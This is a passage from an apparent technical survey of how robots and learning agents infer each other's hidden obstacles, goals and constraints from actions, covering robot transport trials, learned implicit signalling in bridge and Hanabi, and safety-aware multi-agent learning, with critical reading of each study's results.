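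| Each treats the other as an expert | 13 | 4.92 | 1.593 |
| Each prepares for the worst case | 2 | 6.23 | 1.651 |
| N-PACE | 4 | 4.86 | 1.599 |
| N-PACE with η = 0.1 | 1 | 5.42 | 1.521 |
| N-PACE with η = 1 | 0 | 5.44 | 1.499 |
| N-PACE with η = 10 | 0 | 5.45 | 1.489 |

With η = 1, the cars used about 12% more control effort than with N-PACE alone, but crossed about 6% faster. Preparing for the worst case took more effort and time, and still led to two collisions. The absence of collisions in 300 runs is encouraging, but the true collision rate could still be as high as about 1%.

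Soltanian and Zhang also prove that increasing η never increases the partner's error after the next update. They summarize this as "Intent communication never hurts", but the proof covers only the accuracy of the partner's estimate, one step at a time. The signalling car can still do worse at its own task.

Informing can also be the cheapest way to do the task. Hans Witsenhausen showed this in 1968 with a problem for two controllers. A position x₀ varies randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 5. The first controller sees x₀ exactly and shifts it by u₁, which gives x₁ = x₀ + u₁. The second sees x₁ with random noise of standard deviation 1 and chooses u₂ to match x₁. Together they want to minimize the average of

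0.04 · u₁² + (x₁ − u₂)²

The first controller is penalized for moving, while the second can move without penalty but has only a noisy view of the position. If each controller's action must be proportional to what it observes, the lowest possible penalty is about 0.96. If the first controller instead shifts every positive position to +5 and every negative one to −5, the second can almost always tell which of the two it is observing, despite the noise. The penalty then falls to about 0.40, nearly all of it from the first controller's movements.

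This counterexample shows that proportional control is not always best when two controllers have different information, even in linear problems with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise. It is best in such problems for a single controller with full memory, so it had seemed natural to expect the same for two. But the first controller's action changes both the state and what the second can learn about it, so even a team with a single shared goal cannot always separate the problem of how to act from that of how to inform.

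### Feigned and hidden constraints

The agents in these models have no reason to deceive each other, or no opportunity. In the cascade model, an agent's payoff does not depend on what later agents do, so it gains nothing by misleading them. Bikhchandani and colleagues therefore reasonably suggest that actions may be the most credible source of information, since "actions speak louder than words". But drivers competing for a gap do care what others do next, so they may have a reason to mislead each other.

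In N-PACE, signalling could easily become deception. An agent that replaced its true cost with a false one in the signalling term would choose actions that taught its partner the false value. Misleading a robot that uses inverse safety filtering would be even simpler. The deceiver could add an imaginary obstacle to its own list, and its filter would correct its actions as if the obstacle were real. The correction would satisfy all the equations, so its partners would infer an obstacle where the deceiver wanted them to.

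Whether such a trick is worthwhile depends on how much the agent gives up to perform it. Suppose two rival robots, A and B, use an aisle that is blocked on 20% of days, and only A can see whether it is blocked. When the aisle is open, A can pretend that it is blocked by taking a detour that delays it by 10 seconds. If B then stays away, A gains 30 seconds. Staying away delays B by 30 seconds, and entering a blocked aisle delays it by 120, so B should enter only if the probability of a blockage is below 25%.

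If A never pretended the aisle was blocked, B would believe every detour, and A would gain by pretending. If A always pretended, a detour would leave the probability of a blockage at 20%, and B would ignore it. At equilibrium, A pretends on 75% of the days when the aisle is open, so a detour raises the probability of a blockage only from 20% to 25%. B stays away after a third of the detours it sees.

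If the detour delayed A by more than 30 seconds, A would never pretend, and B could trust every detour. Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market relies on a similar condition. An employer can infer something about a worker's ability from a qualification if workers without that ability would not find it worth obtaining. Safety filters make this condition hard to meet because they keep corrections as small as possible. Small corrections disrupt an honest robot's work very little, but for the same reason a dishonest robot can easily imitate them.

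An agent may also want to hide a real constraint. For example, a driver who must stop early because of weak brakes might not want a rival to know. A robot can conceal an obstacle by choosing a large γ, so that its filter reacts only at the last moment, or by taking a route on which the constraint never becomes active. It can no longer conceal the obstacle once avoiding it requires a visible change of course.

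Avoiding a place is weaker evidence than entering it. Any agent willing to take a detour can act as if an aisle were blocked, but an agent that must not hit an obstacle cannot drive through a place where it knows there is one. If A drives down the aisle, B can conclude that A knows of no obstacle there, though A may have missed one.

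## Trials with simulated and physical robot teams

Robots that carry an object together have no reason to deceive each other, and each can sense the forces that the others apply to the load. Carrying tasks are therefore well suited to testing whether a robot can learn about a hidden obstacle from its partner.

### Forces in place of messages

Researchers used these forces to coordinate teams long before they used them to infer constraints. *Learning Environment Constraints in Collaborative Robotics*, by Bujarbaruah and colleagues, cites earlier studies, including one in which Groß and Dorigo (2004) had a group of robots transport an object to a target that only some of them could sense. Wang and Schwager (2016) designed a team that amplified a leader's force without communication. In *Multi-Quadruped Cooperative Object Transport*, Pandit, Shrestha and Fern (2025) trained four-legged robots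 with arms to pinch, lift and move objects that they could not grasp. The same control policy worked for teams of two to ten robots in simulation and on real robots with light objects.

A robot can yield to a force without identifying its cause. If its partner pushes left, the robot moves left, whether the partner is heading for a door on the left or avoiding a table on the right. To infer a constraint, the robot also needs information about how the partner would have pushed if there had been nothing to avoid.

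### A follower whose rule the leader can invert

Bujarbaruah and colleagues solve this problem by giving the follower a simple rule and telling the leader what the rule is. Their two simulated robots hold the ends of a rigid rod 1.6 m long. Each detects obstacles within 1.2 m of itself and cannot tell the other about them. The leader plans a path to the target around the obstacles it knows of. The follower helps move the rod and reacts to obstacles near its own end, so the follower is the demonstrating agent and the leader is the learning agent.

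When there is no obstacle within a critical distance of 1.1 m, the follower applies half the leader's force. (A table in the paper gives the critical distance as 1.4 m, but that is beyond the range of the robots' sensors.) When there is one, the follower adds a reaction to push itself away from the nearest obstacle point. If d is the distance to that point in metres, the size of the reaction is

extra force = 2.5 N × (1.1 − d) / 1.1

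The leader calculates from the rod's motion what force the follower must have applied, then subtracts half of its own force to find the reaction. If the leader pushes left with 2 N, for example, it expects the follower to push left with 1 N. If the rod instead moves as if the follower were not pushing, the reaction must be 1 N to the right, so the obstacle is to the follower's left. A reaction of 1 N also means that the obstacle is 0.44 m inside the critical distance, or 0.66 m from the follower.

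The leader can infer an obstacle's direction and distance from a single reaction force, because the follower's reaction, unlike a safety filter's correction, does not depend on an unknown multiplier. If there is no reaction, the leader can infer that the follower has detected nothing within 1.1 m. The rule does not guarantee safety, because the leader can push with 5 N and the follower's reaction is only 2.5 N even when it is touching an obstacle.

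The method also depends on accurate measurements of the rod's velocity. The simulated robots and rod together weigh only 90 g, so a velocity error of 1 cm/s over 0.02 s would look like a force of about 0.045 N and shift the inferred obstacle by about 2 cm. With a load of 20 kg, the same error would look like a force of 10 N, four times the follower's largest reaction.

### Switching roles in tight spaces

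The leader learns about only one obstacle point per time step, whereas the follower's simulated laser scanner takes a reading every 3.6 degrees. If the follower's end of the rod enters a tight corner, the leader may know only one point on a wall when it needs the whole outline. Bujarbaruah and colleagues therefore have the robots switch roles when the obstacle point is within 0.8 m of the follower, so that the robot that can see the corner plans the path.

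Both robots calculate this distance, so they switch at the same moment without a message, as long as the leader's estimate is accurate. If the estimate has large errors, Bujarbaruah and colleagues suggest switching at fixed intervals instead.

Three strategies were tested in 100 trials each. The start, target and obstacle shapes stayed the same, but the positions of two obstacles varied. A trial succeeded if the rod and robots hit nothing and the original leader came within 0.5 m of the target in 90 steps, or 2.7 seconds.

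| Result | No inference | Inference with fixed roles | Inference with role switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful trials | 0% | 24% | 86% |
| Trials with a collision | 100% | 56% | 14% |
| Trials that ran out of time | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Average steps in trials without a collision | – | 87 | 49 |

In the trials without inference, the follower still pushed away from obstacles, but the leader inferred nothing from this and the team crashed every time. Inference alone prevented 44 of the 100 collisions. The further improvement with role switching is harder to attribute to inference, because the robot that takes over as leader can see the nearby obstacles. The researchers did not test a team that switched at fixed intervals without inference, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from better sensing.

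The trials also used one difficult layout, chosen so that an obstacle on the follower's side blocked the leader's route. They show that inference can help a team in such a layout, but they do not measure how often a team would need it.

### How often to switch

The idea of switching roles comes from *Learning from My Partner's Actions*, in which Losey, Li and colleagues call the demonstrating agent the speaker and the learning agent the listener. The speaker acts only on what it has observed, while the listener also uses what it infers from the speaker. Without these roles, each robot's action is partly a response to the other's, and neither can tell which part reflects an obstacle.

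Taking turns need not make the team's movements worse on average. Suppose the best force for a robot, given everything the team knows, is 3 N, but as a speaker it applies 2 N to convey what it sees. When it becomes the listener, it can apply 4 N to compensate. Losey and colleagues prove that a team that alternates roles this way can match one with full communication if each action completely reveals what the robot observes and the robots switch roles infinitely fast. They also give an example of a system that no team with fixed roles can keep stable.

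In a simulated test of slower switching, two robots carried a table through 1,000 random environments for each setting. Each robot could see half the obstacles and knew their size. The results table gives the percentage of environments in which the team reached its goal without a collision.

| Number of obstacles | Switch every step | Switch every 4 steps | Switch every 16 steps | Fixed speaker and listener | Two speakers |
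|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.5% | 91.4% | 82.7% | 87.2% | 75.7% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 78.6% | 65.6% | 73.5% | 54.5% |
| 8 | 92.4% | 58.6% | 43.4% | 53.9% | 30.5% |

Two speakers learn nothing from each other but still succeeded in three-quarters of the environments with two obstacles, so a team in random surroundings often needs no inference. Inference matters much more with eight obstacles, where switching roles every step tripled the success rate. Switching every 16 steps was worse than not switching.

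Noise weakened this advantage. When the robots observed each other's actions with random errors of about 10%, success with eight obstacles fell from 92.4% to 51.2%. Teams that exchanged messages with the same proportion of noise had a success rate of 55.3%, so relying on actions was not much more vulnerable to noise than relying on messages.

Losey and colleagues also had two robot arms place a rod on a table. Each arm could see one of two obstacles, and at first they planned to move the rod in opposite directions. The arms succeeded when they switched roles every half second. With fixed roles, or with two speakers, they hit the same obstacle. The paper gives no success rate for the arms, so the trial shows that the method can work on real hardware but not how reliably.

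### Two inference methods and two kinds of constraint

The agents in Nguyen and colleagues' system also switch roles at every step, but learning agents ignore private obstacles until their turn comes. The researchers simulated a two-robot team in 100 runs, each with two or three randomly placed obstacles, and compared four versions of the system.

In each version, the demonstrating agent avoids obstacles using either a control barrier function or a plain distance constraint, which makes the agent react late. Its partner infers the obstacles using either the KKT conditions or action matching, a trial-and-error search that stops after 100 iterations so that it can run in real time.

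| Avoidance | Inference | Collisions per run | False inferences per run | Position error | Real obstacles discovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier function | KKT conditions | 0.1 ± 0.6 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.001 ± 0.008 | 90% |
| Barrier function | Action matching | 0.4 ± 1.8 | 7.4 ± 8.5 | 1.497 ± 1.235 | 80% |
| Plain distance | KKT conditions | 5.6 ± 3.7 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.002 ± 0.011 | 19% |
| Plain distance | Action matching | 6.7 ± 3.7 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | – | 0% |

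Each run had at most three obstacles, so the average of 5.6 collisions probably counts time steps that robots spent in a forbidden region rather than separate accidents. The best version averaged 0.1 collisions with a large spread, which suggests that a few bad runs account for most of its collisions.

Early reaction made a much bigger difference to safety than the choice of inference method. Replacing the KKT method with action matching raised the average number of collisions from 0.1 to 0.4, while replacing the barrier function with a plain distance constraint raised it to 5.6. With the plain constraint, the KKT method located obstacles almost exactly when it found them. But according to Nguyen and colleagues, the demonstrating agent often reacted only after its partner had collided, so there was usually no reaction to infer the obstacle from in time.

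When the informed robot slows down early, the formation constraint also holds back a partner that has inferred the wrong obstacles. This may explain why the team that used action matching had so few collisions despite inferring more than seven nonexistent obstacles per run. Some of these may also have kept the team further from the real ones. Nguyen and colleagues do not report how often or how quickly the teams reached their goals, so the table doesn't show whether the nonexistent obstacles hindered them.

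The tiny position errors in simulation mainly confirm that the software works, because inverting the KKT conditions is an exact calculation when the observer has the right inputs. These runs were also unlikely to reveal the main drawback of early reaction, which is that a small γ magnifies measurement errors. The researchers compared a barrier function with none and did not report results for a range of γ, so their results do not show which value would work best with noisy sensors.

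An obstacle far from the team's route never changes anyone's action, so a partner cannot discover it and does not need to. If the discovery rate is 90%, the other 10% may be obstacles of this kind.

The paper's convergence maps, which plot where each inference method ends up from different starting points, help explain the false inferences. The Newton solver reached the real obstacle from most starting points, while action matching reached it only from starting points in a small circle around it. From other points, action matching diverged or settled on the wrong position. In a run with many corrections, an observer using action matching could add a new false obstacle with each one. But the maps cover only one arrangement, and they do not show how the Newton solver performs from its recommended starting point.

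### Larger teams and a test with real robots

Nguyen and colleagues also simulated a team of three robots and a team of four, in which different robots knew about different obstacles. In both, the robots learned about one another's obstacles and reached their goals safely. In another simulation, two teams of two crossed the same area diagonally. One team reached the middle first and the other waited, so the distance between them never fell below the safety limit. These are single examples, and the paper gives no success rates for larger teams.

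For the hardware test, the researchers used a rope to connect two Unitree Go2 robots, which are four-legged and about the size of a dog. Only the rear robot knew about the obstacles. This arrangement is demanding because the front robot was likely to reach an obstacle first, while the method relies on the rear robot's reactions. The pair had to go around a circular object in one test and through a gap between two walls in the other, with the robots representing the walls' edges as circles. The front robot inferred the obstacles in time, and the pair reached their goals in both tests.

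Motion-capture cameras tracked the robots' positions. Each robot also directly observed the other's filtered action, though the paper doesn't explain how. This action is a commanded acceleration, which cameras cannot measure, so the robots probably received it through a data link. If so, the test shows that they could compute the inference and replan quickly enough to avoid a collision, but it doesn't show that a robot could work out the other's action by watching it.

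That could be much harder, because a small change in acceleration barely changes a robot's position in one step, and a walking robot's body also sways as it moves. An observer could average several steps to reduce the noise, but it would learn about the obstacle later. The test also does not show what happens when the robots rely on their own cameras, plan differently from each other, or meet an obstacle whose shape the observer does not know.

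### What the observers knew in advance

Bujarbaruah et al., Losey et al. and Nguyen et al. all give the observer the other robot's decision rule, whether that is a follower's reaction, a speaker's policy or a safety filter. Zhang et al. group inverse safety filtering with methods that require knowing the system's dynamics and how the demonstrating agent chooses its actions.

This assumption is reasonable for a warehouse fleet from one manufacturer, but much less reasonable for a person or a robot from another company. It also makes the trials easier, because an unexpected movement has few possible causes. An observer with the wrong rule could mistake an ordinary movement for a reaction to an obstacle. The ground-robot tests of inverse games do not address this problem, because the observer knew what the robots were trying to minimize.

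### An approximate model of a human partner

Some trials from 2025 and 2026 relax these assumptions, although the observer usually has to infer something simpler than the position of a hidden obstacle. In the study by Yang and Mavrogiannis, 24 people each carried a light stick with a robot past an obstacle that both could see. The robot had only a rough model of its partner, which assumed that people who wanted to pass on one side were more likely to move in directions that took the stick around that side. On an existing dataset, this model of actions identified the correct side only 72.4% of the time.

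The robot's controller penalized movements that left the person uncertain about the side. It succeeded in 98.6% of its 72 trials, compared with 88.9% for the same controller without the penalty and 51.4% for one that followed paths learned from human demonstrations, each also tested in 72 trials. Successful trials averaged 28.5 seconds with the penalty and 28.9 seconds without it.

With the penalty, the robot moved aside earlier and took a wider path. Without it, the robot often headed straight for the goal, then tried to pass the obstacle on the opposite side from the person. As in the simulations of Nguyen and colleagues, an early reaction gave the partner time to respond. But conveying a choice between left and right takes much less information than conveying an obstacle's coordinates, and the robot knew where the obstacle was from the start. The robot also moved at no more than 0.3 m/s,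 which gave people plenty of time to adapt.

### Partners that do not always choose the best action

A robot may need to infer constraints that lie in its partner's body instead of the surroundings. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulated robots with faults that limited their joints, speed or directions of movement. A helper watched a faulty robot carry an object with another robot, then replaced the faulty robot's partner in a new task with obstacles.

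A single movement is hard to interpret because the faulty robot may have avoided an action only because it didn't need it. Its partner may also have compensated for the fault, so that the object moved normally. The helper therefore calculates how likely both robots' actions would be under each possible limit, and gives more weight to the limits that make those actions more likely. In the task with two arms on fixed bases, watching both robots roughly halved the inference error compared with watching only the faulty one.

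Unlike a robot that inverts a safety filter, the helper does not assume that every action is optimal. Its model makes better actions more probable, and it considers several possible levels of randomness. After eight demonstrations, the helpers had the following success rates in new tasks:

| Task | Helper told the true limits | Ye and colleagues' inference | Earlier inference method | Helper unaware of the limits |
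|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying a rod in two dimensions | 96.3% | 92.6% | 55.6% | 51.9% |
| Two arms on fixed bases | 88.9% | 85.2% | 44.4% | 0.0% |
| Two arms on mobile bases | 70.4% | 63.0% | 37.0% | 25.9% |

These percentages are consistent with 27 runs per task. If so, a helper that inferred the limits had only one or two fewer successes than one that knew them. A helper that copied the demonstrated actions never succeeded in the new tasks, so the knowledge that transferred was about what the partner could do.

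The agents' randomness still came from the same kind of model the helper used to interpret them. The helper also knew the robots' goals and dynamics, saw their actions without error, and chose from a fixed list of 172 to 2,665 possible faults, depending on the task. The results show that an observer can cope with imperfect actions, but not that it can cope with a partner who makes decisions in an unexpected way.

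### Inferring a push instead of an obstacle

Cao, An and colleagues (2026), in *PAINT*, remove the need for a model of the partner's decisions. Their four-legged robots use an arm to hold one end of a load and estimate the partner's push from their own joints, without a force sensor. The motion of the arm depends on the torque from its motors and on the push, so the robot can infer the push from the part of the motion that the motors do not explain:

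Jᵀw = torque needed for the observed motion − torque from the motors

Here w is the push, made up of a force and a turning force, and the matrix J relates it to the joints. Solving this equation directly would require an accurate model of the robot and its contact with the load. Cao and colleagues instead train a neural network to estimate w from a short history of joint movements, using simulated pushes of up to 40 N. The robot then moves in the direction of the estimated push. This method worked with real robots and human partners on uneven ground.

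This comes closer than the rope test did to inferring a partner's action from noisy physical signals. But the robot treats the push as its partner's intended direction and does not infer the reason for it. It could follow a partner around an obstacle without learning that the obstacle exists, and might steer into it on the way back. With several partners on a rigid load, it senses only their combined push, so it also cannot tell which of them reacted.

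The same distinction applies to *HINT-Blimp* (2026), in which a person guides a robotic blimp with pushes and voice commands. In one experiment, an obstacle that only the person knew about blocked the straight path to the intended goal. In one example, the person first pushed the blimp towards a different goal and then said "go right", which sent it around the obstacle. The blimp had to infer the goal and a curved path, but not the obstacle's position. Because the voice command is an explicit message, the experiment does not test implicit communication alone.

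A robot could combine these approaches by estimating its partner's push and then inferring the obstacle that prompted it. *Communication-Free Obstacle Localization from Aggregate Wrench Measurements in Leader–Follower Cooperative Transport* (2026) addresses this problem using the combined force and turning force on a shared load. To distinguish a reaction to an obstacle from an ordinary push, the robot would still need to predict how its partner would have moved on an open floor.

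## Experiments with agents trained by reinforcement learning

In the carrying trials, designers specified how the robots should interpret each other's movements. Agents trained by reinforcement learning might learn this themselves, along with which movements a partner will understand. This learning is hard to start because an agent gains nothing from signalling until its partner can interpret the signals, and the partner gains nothing from trying to interpret actions that don't yet mean anything.

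### Rewarding an agent for being understood

One solution is to reward agents during training for informing each other. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Communicate Implicitly by Actions*, give each agent two neural networks. The belief network estimates the partner's private information from the partner's past actions. The policy network chooses an action, using this estimate and what the agent can see. Training runs as follows:

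1. The agents learn an initial policy that ignores the partner.
2. They play many games with the current policy, which yields examples of actions paired with the private information behind them.
3. The belief network learns to predict the private information from the actions.
4. The policy network learns to maximize the task reward plus a bonus for improving the partner's belief.
5. The cycle repeats from step 2.

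The bonus for an action is

α · log(p_new / p_best)

where p_new is the probability that the partner gives to the truth after the action, p_best is the highest probability it had given to the truth before, and α sets the weight of the bonus. If an action raises this probability from 50% to 90%, the bonus is about 0.59α. If the agent's next action lowers it to 50% again, the agent loses 0.59α, and it earns nothing for restoring the 90%. It therefore can't collect bonuses by repeatedly confusing its partner and then correcting the confusion.

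The researchers tested the method on bidding in bridge, where two partners can describe their hands only through their bids. The opponents always passed. On 30,000 test deals, the full method scored higher than versions without the bonus or without repeated cycles. A player that ignored its partner learned faster at first, but the full method overtook it after about 400 rounds of training. The bids also acquired meanings. For example, when one player bid one club, its partner raised its estimate of that player's strength in clubs.

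In another test, a guide knew which of three landmarks was a listener's goal, and both earned more reward the closer the listener got to that landmark. A guide trained with the bonus moved to the correct landmark, and the listener learned to follow. Without the bonus, the listener learned to ignore the guide and went to the middle of the three landmarks. The guide had no access to the listener's belief network in this test, so it used its own to estimate what the listener would conclude.

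A stranger could read movement towards a landmark more easily than a bridge bid. Bridge partners can agree on almost any meaning for a bid, and the simulated players shared the same networks. Moving towards a landmark is closer to legible motion, because an agent that wanted to reach the landmark would move in the same way. A simple listener with no belief network could also work with the trained guide, but Tian and colleagues left cooperation between agents with different belief networks for future work.

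### Measuring what passes through position

Agents can also learn to use each other's movements without a bonus. In *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling*, three simulated pursuers try to catch an evader. They receive 50 points for a capture and lose 0.1 for every step without one. If the pursuers are slower than the evader and start with random policies, they almost never catch it, so they have no success to learn from.

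The researchers therefore began with pursuers that were 20% faster than the evader and had them gather their first experience by running straight at it. They then gradually slowed the pursuers. The resulting team could still catch an evader that moved twice as fast as the pursuers. Three alternatives failed once the pursuers moved at 80% of the evader's speed or less: running straight at the evader, encircling it according to a formula, and a version of the trained team whose members could not see each other.

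The last of these comparisons is the most informative because it removes the signal but keeps the training method. Pursuers that could not see each other learned fixed roles, each always approaching from the same side. Pursuers that could see each other also preferred particular sides, but adjusted their approach as the chase developed.

To measure how much information passed through position, the researchers calculated the mutual information between one pursuer's action and a teammate's next action, which is zero if the two are independent. The trained team averaged 0.375 bits per step, compared with at most 0.15 for the other strategies. If each pursuer could only turn left or right, and did both equally often, an observer who saw one pursuer turn could predict its teammate's next turn correctly about 84% of the time at 0.375 bits and 72% at 0.15 bits.

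Mutual information measures correlation, which can arise without communication. Two drivers who brake for the same traffic light act alike even if neither has noticed the other. The pursuers that ran straight at the evader ignored their teammates by design, yet their mutual information score rose slightly at low speeds, an effect called "phantom coordination" in the study. The researchers' case for implicit signals therefore rests more on the failure of the team whose members could not see each other than on the mutual information scores.

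### Turning harmless actions into a code

In *Learning to Communicate Through Implicit Communication Channels*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) set aside certain actions for signalling. These "scouting actions" reveal something about the environment and either leave it unchanged or always change it in the same way. One example is a hint in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. A hint tells another player which of their cards have a particular colour or number, and every hint uses up one token.

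A hint can inform the others in two ways: through what it reveals about the cards, and through the player's choice of that hint over the alternatives. The method turns the choice into a code:

1. The agent decides whether to take an ordinary action or send information.
2. If it sends information, a neural network selects a numbered message.
3. A fixed table, which all the agents share, converts the number into a scouting action.
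4. The other agents see the action and use the table in reverse to recover the number.

The numbers have no meaning at first. In one version of the method, the researchers fill in the table at random, and the agents learn what to use each number for during training. The training program calculates how a small change in a message would have affected the receivers' results and adjusts the sender accordingly. In the other version, the agents first learn to communicate over an ordinary message channel. The researchers then assign the messages to scouting actions and train the agents a little longer.

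Another technique lets one action carry a different message to each receiver. Suppose there are eight possible messages, and a player wants to send 3 to Ann, 6 to Ben and 4 to Cal. The sum is 13, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 8, so the player takes scouting action 5. Ann can see Ben's and Cal's cards, so she can work out that their messages are 6 and 4. The only message for her that gives a remainder of 5 is 3. Ben and Cal can work out theirs in the same way.

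The choice of action can carry much more information than its visible effect. In a number-guessing game, each of three players has a digit that only the other two can see. A hint reveals whether one of the seven segments in another player's digit is lit, which is at most 1 bit. But a player chooses from 14 hints, so the choice can convey up to 3.8 bits, more than the 3.3 needed to specify a digit. Agents with a random table finished in 8.63 turns on average, while agents trained by a standard method took about 12.4. Three of these turns are guesses, so the agents with the table used about 5.6 hints, compared with 9.4 for the others.

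In a grid world where agents could see one another's goals but not their own, the method scored 2.17 times as high as the standard method. In Hanabi it averaged 24.91 points out of 25, compared with 23.81 for the best earlier learning method. The Hanabi scores come from the best of several training runs, so they reflect the method's best performance more than its typical performance.

These agents still depend on the researchers to choose the scouting actions and supply the shared table, and learn only what to signal and when. A newcomer without the table would miss the coded message. The approach also doesn't suit a robot near an obstacle, because a swerve changes where the robot goes, so the robot can't freely use it as a code for something else. Wang and colleagues leave environments without scouting actions to future work.

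### Letting an expert take the penalties

*Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ndousse, Eck and colleagues, 2020) tests something closer to learning what to avoid. Agents move around a grid with three identical goal tiles, which they must visit repeatedly in a hidden order that changes each episode. An agent earns 1 point for the first tile it reaches and for each correct tile after that, and loses 1.5 for a wrong one. A random choice of second tile is right half the time, so it loses 0.25 points on average. Agents that trained alone all learned to stop after the first tile.

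A novice that shares the grid with an expert could instead watch which tiles the expert visits. The expert does not try to teach and gains nothing if the novice succeeds. But agents change from red to blue as they collect rewards and turn red again when they receive a penalty, so the novice can see how well the expert is doing.

Novices trained with standard reinforcement learning did not learn to use the information in an expert's actions, because this method strengthens actions that led to reward, and watching an expert earns no reward. The researchers therefore also trained the novice's network to predict the next image it would see. When an expert does something unexpected, the prediction is wrong, and training on that error changes the network even though the novice has earned no reward. To predict well, the network has to represent how the expert behaves.

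With this addition, most training runs produced novices that outscored the experts, although some runs failed completely. The successful novices waited while an expert found the correct order and took any penalties, then followed it. They also did well with new experts in a version with four goals and in two kinds of maze, where agents trained to copy recorded experts did poorly. The old routes were useless in these new settings, so the novices were relying on a learned habit of using an expert's behavior.

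In one run that the researchers followed closely, the novice became dependent on experts and stopped exploring when it was alone. Switching to 75% solo and 25% shared episodes solved this, and the novice then did better alone than agents that had always trained alone. The size of the penalty also mattered. Without a penalty, novices did not learn to rely on experts, because they lost nothing by trying things out.

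### Explicit safety messages as a comparison

In some systems, agents tell each other about safety directly. *Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Learning for Dynamic Network Bridging* (Galliera, Mitsopoulos and colleagues, 2024) trains simulated drones to form a chain that relays communications between two moving targets. Each drone is certain to stay within a region around its current target position. Before the region moves, a safety filter checks whether it would overlap with a neighbor's. If so, the drone stays where it is. Two drones can therefore block each other indefinitely, and the researchers rely on training to teach the drones to avoid this.

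Each pair of neighboring drones also receives one bit indicating whether the filter has just blocked a move because of that pair. This signal is unambiguous, whereas an observer in inverse safety filtering has to infer such a block from its partner's action.

The researchers trained drones in four ways and tested each version in 100 episodes, always with the filter switched on.

| Training | Coverage of the link between targets | Filter activations per episode |
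|---|---|---|
| No filter | 37.6% | 27.0 |
| Filter and activation bit | 50.1% | 20.5 |
| Filter, activation bit and a penalty for each activation | 45.0% | 15.3 |
| As above, with the episode ending at an activation | 10.9% | 9.8 |

The last row shows why aiming for few filter activations is not enough. A drone that keeps well away from the others rarely triggers its filter but can't help form a chain.

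The improvement from the first row to the second is substantial, but the table doesn't show how much of it comes from the bit, because drones in the second row also practiced with the filter and no drones practiced with the filter without the bit. In a separate comparison, drones that had a bit for each pair earned more reward and triggered fewer activations than drones that only had a bit for each drone. This suggests that knowing which neighbor is in the way helps, although the first group also received relative positions and distances directly.

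The drones in this system report danger after it has blocked a move. In *Co2PO* (Patel and Truong, 2026), agents warn each other earlier. Each agent estimates the probability that it will incur a safety cost within the next few steps. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the agent posts a message on a shared blackboard with the estimate, a summary of its state, its intention, and a signal about whether it will yield. Other agents read up to three of the most relevant messages before they act. The threshold adjusts so that agents post only about 5% of the time.

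In four simulated movement tasks with a cost budget of 25 per episode, the best policies that met the budget had returns about 7% higher than those of MAPPO-Lagrangian, a standard method that penalizes safety costs during training. When Patel and Truong removed the blackboard in two of the tasks, returns fell from 2,054 to 1,907 and from 1,468 to 1,365. MAPPO-Lagrangian had scored 1,904 and 1,374 in the same tasks, so the blackboard messages seem to account for nearly all of the improvement.

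The messages made the agents more productive, but the system was less safe than the standard method, MAPPO-Lagrangian. Its final cost averaged 12.3, within the budget of 25 but well above MAPPO-Lagrangian's 1.5. Depending on the task, 29% to 45% of its evaluation episodes went over budget, compared with none for MAPPO-Lagrangian. The paper's summary gives an average peak cost of 231, while its detailed results imply about 137, and both are far over budget. Patel and Truong accept these early violations in exchange for faster learning, which may be reasonable in simulation but not for physical robots. In two harder navigation tasks, no method met the budget.

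Agents that posted only when they predicted danger did better than agents that posted at every step. Looking eight steps ahead, instead of judging only the present step, cut the average final cost from 19.3 to 9.4. A small γ in a safety filter has a similar benefit.

Both systems need a working communication link while the agents act, so they are exposed to the bandwidth limits and corrupted messages that Lee and colleagues simulated. Neither paper tests a version in which agents infer the same information from movement instead, so the results don't show how much worse a team would perform without the link.

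### Which experiments transfer a constraint

Most of these experiments do not test the transfer of a constraint, which requires an agent to start respecting a limit that it did not know about before it observed others.

| Experiment | What agents learn from each other | Transfer of an unknown constraint? |
|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | Hidden cards or a goal | No |
| *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling* | Where teammates are heading | No |
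| Wang and colleagues | Hidden digits, goals or cards | No |
| Ndousse and colleagues | Which order of goals avoids penalties | Nearly, but the penalty is a cost |
| Galliera and colleagues | Whether a known distance constraint is active | No |
| Patel and Truong | Predicted danger and intentions | No, the whole team trains under the same budget |

The goal-tile experiment comes closest to constraint inference because the novice finds out from the expert which moves to avoid. But the novice only has to follow the expert, whereas a learner in inverse constrained reinforcement learning has to work out the rule.

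### Partners that did not train together

Most of these agents had the same kinds of partners in testing as in training. Agents often fail at zero-shot coordination, which is cooperation between agents that have never trained together, because they have learned arbitrary conventions that new partners do not share.

Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, try to avoid such conventions by encouraging agents to direct their visual attention to the same prominent objects. This improved cooperation with unknown partners, probably because strangers can see the same objects even without a shared code. A swerve around an obstacle has a similar advantage over a coded hint, since its meaning depends on the obstacle rather than on an agreement.

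An unfamiliar partner may also be out of sight some of the time. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that uses its history with a partner to infer the partner's hidden location and habits. The agent had the highest average score of the methods compared on three benchmarks with unseen partners, and the researchers also tested it with people. These two studies concern where partners are, what they attend to and how they tend to behave, but neither tests whether an agent can discover a limit that its partner obeys.

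### Inferring a prohibition from peers

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this directly with agents based on large language models. A newcomer enters a simulated place, such as a café or a clothing store, where everyone else is subject to a hidden rule. The rule might forbid a particular zone or exit, limit movement to certain turns, require a zigzag queue, or reserve seats for people with a certain shirt colour. The researchers made all 50 rules arbitrary so that a model could not rely on prior knowledge of good manners.

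Agents can break the rule, but those that do receive a penalty and a red X that everyone can see. The newcomer has 200 steps to pursue its own goals, watch the others and write down what it thinks the rule is. It then has to complete new tasks using only this description, both in the same layout and in an unfamiliar one. In every test, the shortest route breaks the rule. An attempt succeeds only if the newcomer completes the task without breaking the rule, so the rule is a constraint in the test even though breaking it during learning only brings a penalty.

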